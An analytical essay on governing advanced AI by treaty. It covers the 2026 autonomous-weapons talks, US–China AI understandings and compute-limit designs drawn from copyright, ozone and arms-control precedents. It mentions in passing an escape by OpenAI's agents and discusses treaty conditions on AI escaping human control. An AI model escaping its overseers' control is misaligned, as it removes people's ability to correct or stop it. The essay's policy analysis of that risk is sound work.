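The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties can add protocols for new kinds of weapons, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. Since 2013, the parties have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control.

Before the review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules for these weapons. Early in the week a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But the parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal.

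Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the text changed:

- **Thursday evening.** The draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
- **Friday afternoon.** A new version proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly restate existing law.
- **Saturday, about 2 a.m.** Delegates considered a mandate to negotiate an "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which might or might not be binding.
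- **Saturday, by 3.30 a.m.** "Negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. It did not open treaty negotiations.

Løvold reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and, on the last night, objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. He also blames the United States for weakening the drafts, but gives fewer details. The evidence of a veto is therefore stronger for Russia, though the United States may not have needed to use its own, since one objection was enough. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that activists blamed both countries.

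Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", although she acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted more. The parties now have a deadline and a mandate to produce something, but critics reply that it could be a non-binding declaration, and that Russia or the United States can block anything stronger because decisions require consensus. The drafting history supports the critics, because the conference agreed only after removing wording that pointed towards new legal limits.

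Supporters could continue negotiating outside this convention, as governments dissatisfied with its rules on landmines did in the 1990s. Those governments adopted a landmine ban in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China.

### Talks between the United States and China

President Trump and President Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, they formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for discussing AI incidents.

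*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, and the Chinese one refers to AI. Each announced the channel in a single sentence without defining an incident, leaving it unclear whether an error that exposed customers' data would count, or only something as serious as the escape of OpenAI's agents.

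Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. But according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

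The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the commitment: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

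If an AI system chose a target and launched a single drone strike without human approval, that would break the first version but might not break the second. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Xi and Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

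In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the restrictions would not affect the military understanding.

As of 5 December, neither government appears to have confirmed that the dialogue's planned November round took place. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They can expand their understandings without amending a treaty, but either can abandon them just as easily.

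Graylin describes a proposal from a session in Shanghai to make such cooperation more precise. Countries would agree on categories of incident, a standard form for reports and thresholds for which incidents need attention. They would not need the same AI laws. The proposal's model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which lasted although neither side trusted the other.

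### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It is domestic, but it covers several of the world's leading AI developers. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

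No foreign government is a party to the accord, so none can demand that a company keep its promises. Auditors might reveal weaknesses in how a company manages risk, but the December and January deadlines do not limit the models it may build.

### Comparison with the copyright treaties

| Arrangement | Proposal or first talks | Agreement | In force | Likely holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Drafting began in 2022 | May 2024 | No | United States, China, Russia |
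| WAICO | July 2025 | July 2026 | Unclear | United States and its main allies |
| Autonomous weapons instrument | 2013 | Due by 2028 | No | Russia, United States |
| US–China incident channel | Dialogue agreed in May 2026 | September 2026 | Not a treaty | Open only to the two countries |

Governments adopted the Council of Europe convention about a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT, while the first copyright treaty to cover the web came five years after the web itself. But AI is much older than ChatGPT, and the convention deals with AI's effects on human rights rather than the control of advanced systems. "Full protection", the third measure used for copyright, has no clear equivalent for AI, because governments have not agreed on what adequate control would require.

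By early December 2026, the AI convention had been open for signature for 27 months without taking effect. The Phonograms Convention, which also needed five ratifications, took effect in about 18 months. Even if enough states ratified the AI convention immediately, it could not take effect before 1 April 2027, almost 31 months after it opened. The Rome Convention of 1961 took about as long.

The rivalry between AI forums also differs from the one in copyright. Unesco's copyright treaty of 1952 covered the same subject as the Berne Convention on easier terms. WAICO and Pax Silica compete for influence but have mostly different tasks, and Kazakhstan joined both within a month. The parallel would be closer if WAICO adopted weaker safety standards than another body, because states could then choose the easier set.

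Countries that refuse to join could matter more for an AI treaty than they did for copyright. The Berne Union protected its members' authors from one another's publishers for a century without the United States. According to the UN panel's first report, as summarised by Tanner and colleagues, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China had 15 per cent. A treaty on developing advanced AI that included neither country would miss most of the activity it was meant to govern.

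## Which lessons hold for a treaty on advanced AI

The history of copyright treaties is most useful for deciding how to organise an AI treaty and keep it up to date. It offers the least guidance on detecting secret violations or coping with a leading state that refuses to join. A treaty on reporting incidents or testing models could follow the copyright pattern fairly closely, but one that limited how powerful AI systems may become would face problems that copyright treaties never had.

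### Pirated books and hidden AI projects

A firm that pirates a novel has to offer it to customers, so the author or her publisher can usually find the pirated copy and sue, and governments rarely need to inspect anything.

A developer could train a dangerous AI model without offering it to anyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and a large role for intelligence agencies. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task.

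Advanced AI could also do irreparable harm, such as human extinction, for which no court could compensate the victims. In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome that bad if AI came to outperform people at every task. Other researchers think the danger is much smaller.

Holdouts also matter more, because a limit on AI development would lose much of its value if one capable state ignored it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A partial treaty would therefore gain some time, but its members would give up an advantage to those outside it.

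### Few developers and few chip makers

In some ways AI is easier to control than copying. Anyone with a printing press could pirate a book, and now anyone with a computer can. But training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, most of which are made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff in total.

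Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they use so much electricity and give off so much heat. The draft treaty measures them in units of one Nvidia H100 chip. It says intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 of these chips and could probably find one with 10,000. It describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 chips and says it might be quite difficult below 100.

This advantage may shrink. Research suggests that better training methods have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three. Inspectors could probably find a project with 10,000 chips, but they might miss one with 370.

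For this reason the draft would also ban some AI research, and inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. No copyright treaty has required governments to supervise people so closely.

### Is arms control a better comparison?

Arms control treaties deal with secrecy, rival powers and catastrophic harm, so they may seem a better guide than copyright. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that the closest precedent may be START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. The draft by Scher and colleagues borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. In these inspections, a government must open a suspected site at short notice, which the draft sets at 24 hours.

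But AI differs from nuclear weapons as well. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and sets out the main criticisms of doing so. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies do much of the AI research, software is hard to detect, and experts disagree about the risks.

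Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can still show what is likely to fail. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one work Hatz reviews, it did so because it believed the plan would preserve American dominance, and the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. An AI treaty that froze the American lead might look just as unfair to China.

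Arms control treaties are a better guide than copyright treaties to inspections and to a bargain between the United States and China. The negotiators of START could count missiles and bombers that their own governments owned. Copyright treaties are more useful for regulating a technology that private companies sell and keep changing, because their negotiators had to write rules for industries whose next product they could not foresee.

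### A stable core with later protocols

Since 1971, states have not revised the Berne Convention's copyright articles and have added separate treaties instead. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, considers a more deliberate version of this approach for AI, called a framework convention. States first agree on broad duties and set up a regular conference. They then negotiate protocols, which are further treaties that fill in the details and are usually open only to members of the convention.

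For example, the convention could oblige every member to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and a later protocol could say which tests a developer must run. Governments could wait to settle the details until they understood the technology. A broad first text is also meant to keep the United States, China and their partners in one system instead of two.

The main risk of a framework convention is that the detailed protocols come too late. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the UN climate convention did, and the first protocol to the Convention on Biological Diversity took ten years. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, though, took effect within four months of its parent convention. Villalobos and Maas also report the view that states choose a framework because they are already deadlocked, in which case the protocols will be hard to negotiate too.

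They therefore recommend a hybrid. The convention itself would set firm bans where states already agree, include some way to check compliance from the start, and list protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by set dates.

The copyright record supports the hybrid. The 1886 text bound its members to national treatment at once and left photographs to national law. But leaving an issue for later can mean a long delay, since members took another 22 years to agree on a duty to protect photographs.

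A limit on AI development should be in the convention itself rather than in a protocol that states can decline. Suppose China joined the convention but not a protocol that capped the size of AI models. American companies would have to stop at the cap while Chinese ones carried on, so the United States would probably also refuse the protocol. Rules on testing, incident reports and sharing benefits suit protocols better, because they are useful even if some states stay out.

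Governments would find it much harder to agree on the main text if it included the limit. Villalobos and Maas see growing support for banning some kinds of AI, but they rely partly on UN resolutions that call for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems. Governments can support that phrase without accepting any limit, and no international agreement had set a limit by the end of 2026. The first version of a hybrid treaty might therefore contain firm duties only on reporting and testing.

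### Functions or numbers

The 1996 copyright treaty describes online access by what the public can do, without naming the internet, and it still covers services built since. An AI treaty could likewise name the abilities it forbids. Finke's examples include the ability to self-copy without human help and the ability to carry out cyberattacks above a certain level. Such a rule would not need loosening as computers improved, because it would refer directly to the dangerous abilities.

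The difficulty is that developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit abilities, but nobody can reliably predict them. They use training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Their draft has three bands:

- **Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations.** Members must ban the training run. This is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was close to the state of the art in mid-2025.
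- **Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>.** The developer needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
- **Below 10<sup>22</sup>.** The developer needs no approval.

The draft would leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. A group that size would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Numerical limits also have a precedent in arms control. A 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

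Copyright treaties could use loose wording because disagreements over it did little harm. American and European courts can differ over whether offering a song online infringes copyright, and the treaty survives. But if the United States and China disagreed under an AI treaty about which AI abilities were dangerous, each might conclude that the other was cheating.

An AI treaty therefore needs both kinds of rule. The main text can state the purpose in terms of function, and an annex can set numerical limits that inspectors can check and members can change. The draft already works roughly like this. Its first article bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It then treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

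### What a five-year delay would do to a compute limit

The WIPO Copyright Treaty took about 5.2 years to enter into force. The delay did little damage because a right to control online access to works was as useful in 2002 as in 1996. A fixed limit on training compute would become outdated much faster.

Suppose governments signed a treaty that capped training runs at the size of the largest so far, and the treaty took 5.2 years to enter into force. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the compute used for leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, the largest run would be about 1,350 (4<sup>5.2</sup>) times the limit when the treaty took effect. Growth may have changed since 2024, and shortages of money or electricity could slow it, so the table includes lower rates.

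| Growth in compute per year | Largest run after 5.2 years, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|
| Twofold | 37 |
| Threefold | 300 |
| Fourfold | 1,350 |
| Fivefold | 4,300 |

By then, companies would have built data centres that the treaty stopped them from using to train their largest models, and they would probably lobby against ratification. Models trained above the limit would already exist. Governments cannot recall models that anyone can download, so the draft treaty is meant only to prevent large improvements to them.

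The limit would also have become weaker as a safety measure. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, a training run at the legal limit would by then produce a model that would have taken about 300 times as much compute when governments signed. Industry would find the limit far too strict, even though it allowed much more capable models than the negotiators had intended.

A quicker treaty would reduce the problem but not remove it. The Phonograms Convention took about eighteen months to enter into force, and with fourfold annual growth the largest training run would be eight times the limit by then. Signatories could apply the limit provisionally from the day they signed, as governments did with the GATT from 1948. Otherwise they should set the limit when the treaty takes effect, and they would still need a quick way to change it later.

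### How the Montreal Protocol changes its limits

In the Berne Union, one vote against can stop a revision of the copyright articles. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets its members tighten existing limits by majority vote. Article 2(9) sets out the procedure, which the treaty calls an adjustment:

1. The secretariat sends members the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
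2. At the meeting, members try to reach a consensus.
3. If they fail, they can vote. The proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.
4. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the depositary, which keeps the treaty's records, sends out notice of it.

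Members can use this procedure only for substances that the Protocol already covers. To add a new substance, they must amend the Protocol, and an amendment binds only the members that ratify it.

In 1987 members agreed to halve their use of CFCs, a group of chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Later adjustments required developed countries to stop almost all use by 1996. Two sets of adjustments took effect without having to wait for national ratifications. Members adopted one in London on 29 June 1990, and it took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The next set, from November 1992, took effect the following September, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

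Even this would be slow for AI. If training compute grew fourfold a year, the largest training run would more than double in size in the eight months that the London adjustments took. Scher and colleagues propose letting the head of a new technical body change the compute limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and each would have a veto.

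A great power might not accept being outvoted. Limits on ozone-depleting chemicals affected a few industries, many of which found substitutes. A vote on AI could restrict what a government saw as the basis of its economic and military strength. The United States might leave the treaty if it lost such a vote, or refuse to join because it could lose one.

The way votes are counted could help. Originally, a majority under the Montreal Protocol had to represent at least half of the members' consumption of the controlled substances. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this with separate majorities of developing and other countries. The United States has about three-quarters of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers, so a rule like the original one, but based on computing power, would give it a veto and leave China without one. China would probably insist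 on equal treatment.

A workable compromise would let a majority change the numbers, as long as it included both the United States and China. That would leave two vetoes, compared with a potential 182 in the Berne Union. The two rivals could still deadlock, so the treaty should specify what happens if they do. Under the draft, an emergency limit lapses if either country objects. Keeping the stricter limit until both agreed to lift it would be safer, but governments would find that harder to accept.

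### Which states must join first

A limit on AI development should take effect only once both the United States and China have accepted it. The 1971 revision of the Berne Convention had a similar condition, and could not take effect until four named countries had accepted another treaty.

A treaty can also take effect only once it is ratified by states that account for a set share of the activity it regulates. The Montreal Protocol needed ratifications from at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances. A similar rule based on computing power would work badly for AI at present, because the United States alone could meet a two-thirds requirement. Even an 80 per cent requirement could be met without China, since all other countries together have about 85 per cent of computing power. It would be simpler to name the United States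 and China as states that must ratify.

A treaty that needs ratification by a long list of named states risks never entering into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and thirty years later it is still not in force. Each addition to an AI treaty's list would create another veto, which is a reason not to also name the places that make AI chips and chip-making machines, even though naming them might seem sensible.

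Taiwan would be a particular problem, because China does not accept it as a state that can join treaties. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but allows international nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could accept inspections of chip factories in a similar way.

Requiring both the United States and China to join before the treaty takes effect would let either of them block it. But a limit on advanced AI would achieve little without both countries, so this requirement would be a smaller concession than it seems. Other states could accept reporting and testing duties in the meantime.

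### A lighter treaty for those who stay out

The Universal Copyright Convention brought in the United States on easier terms than Berne, but it also made joining Berne less urgent.

A lighter AI treaty could ask holdouts to report serious incidents or to give notice before very large training runs. Scher and colleagues propose similar measures as early steps toward their full treaty. The United States and China would first set up secure lines between officials, then exchange confidential reports each year on their most dangerous systems, and only later negotiate limits. Each step would be useful even if the two countries went no further.

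A treaty with a higher compute limit for reluctant states would be a mistake. In copyright, a lower standard in one country did not stop authors from having stronger protection elsewhere. But AI companies could move their training to countries with the higher limit, and governments held to the lower limit would come under pressure to abandon it.

The Berne Union discouraged members from leaving for an easier treaty by withdrawing protection from those that did. An AI treaty could cut off chips to members that did the same, but that threat would be weak against a country that made its own chips.

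A second treaty is worth having if it adds duties that holdouts will accept and does not change the main limit. It should also commit its members to discuss the stricter treaty by a fixed date, because countries can easily become comfortable with a temporary arrangement, as the Universal Copyright Convention shows.

### Trade as a reason to join

TRIPS spread copyright rules by making them a condition of membership in the World Trade Organization. Villalobos and Maas suggest that an AI treaty could similarly make access to members' markets depend on meeting its safety standards. Members could also share some benefits of AI only with states that followed the rules, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with civilian nuclear power.

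Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, only members could own or operate the chips and factories that might lead to superintelligence, and members would not sell them to anyone else. If Brazil wanted a large data centre for hospitals and universities, it could buy the chips only if it joined and accepted inspections. This would give most countries a strong reason to join. The incentive would also involve the same technology that the treaty regulates, whereas TRIPS exchanged copyright protection for sales of clothing.

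Trade pressure would work poorly on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States has ignored a WTO copyright ruling for more than twenty years because the penalty was small. China already faces American restrictions on advanced chips, which give it a reason to make its own, and the more it can make, the less it would lose by refusing a treaty.

WTO penalties are also set to match the trade that the winning side has lost. That makes sense for unpaid music royalties, but no tariff could match the harm from a dangerous AI system. The draft therefore goes beyond sanctions and would, as a last resort, allow a member to sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of a state or company that was trying to build superintelligence. Members would promise not to retaliate, but a country outside the treaty would have made no such promise. If that country had nuclear weapons,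 attacking it could start the kind of catastrophe that the treaty was meant to prevent.

Hatz also notes the criticism that a club of advanced countries controlling access to chips could deepen global inequality. Developing countries raised similar complaints about TRIPS. Trade is still probably the best way to bring in most states, especially if members also share the benefits of AI. But to join, the United States and China would need to believe that the limit served their own security.

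### How the limits would end

The Berne Convention has no end date, because nobody expects authors to stop needing protection. By contrast, even supporters of limits on AI generally want to relax them once developers can build advanced systems safely, and ending them at the wrong time could be as dangerous as having no limits.

Finke looked for precedents in eight sets of agreements, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its aim. Their exit terms mainly covered countries that wanted to leave early.

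Finke and the draft's authors reach very different answers:

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Who decides to relax the limits | The United States and China, and any later members of the council | The parties, on conditions proposed by a new organisation |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duties on leaving | Hand over or disable large groups of chips | Not specified |

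In Finke's plan, the limits apply from the start, and the new organisation spends the five years working out when it would be safe to relax them. Its conditions for relaxing them must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Under the ozone treaties, by contrast, states first agreed to do research and accepted limits later. Finke's reason for starting with limits is that AI develops much faster than the damage to the ozone layer did.

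The fixed term could make the plan easier to accept, since no government would give up its freedom permanently. But Finke acknowledges that companies might spend the last months preparing to expand as soon as the limits ended. If the parties agree on neither conditions nor an extension, the agreement appears to expire. One objector could therefore end all the limits, whereas one objector in the Berne Union can keep an old rule in place. Finke suggests that agreement among some of the parties could be enough, which would help if the treaty named them in advance.

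The four months' notice is based on how quickly a data centre can be built. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty that buys enough chips to compete with the leaders and starts to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would need to be free to respond within that time. If no outside country could compete, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

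A short notice period also helps a member that wants to break away, because the others have only four months to react. Scher and colleagues would guard against this by making a departing state give up its large groups of chips, but a great power seems unlikely to do so. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, because each government valued the forbidden weapons or defences more than the treaty.

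The best arrangement probably combines the two plans. The limits would continue until the members agreed to relax them, and members would have to review the limits every year or two against conditions drawn up by an expert body. A member could leave on short notice only if a country outside the treaty was close to overtaking it, and inspectors would stay until the notice period ended. Governments would find this harder to sign than a five-year agreement, but a single objector could not end it.
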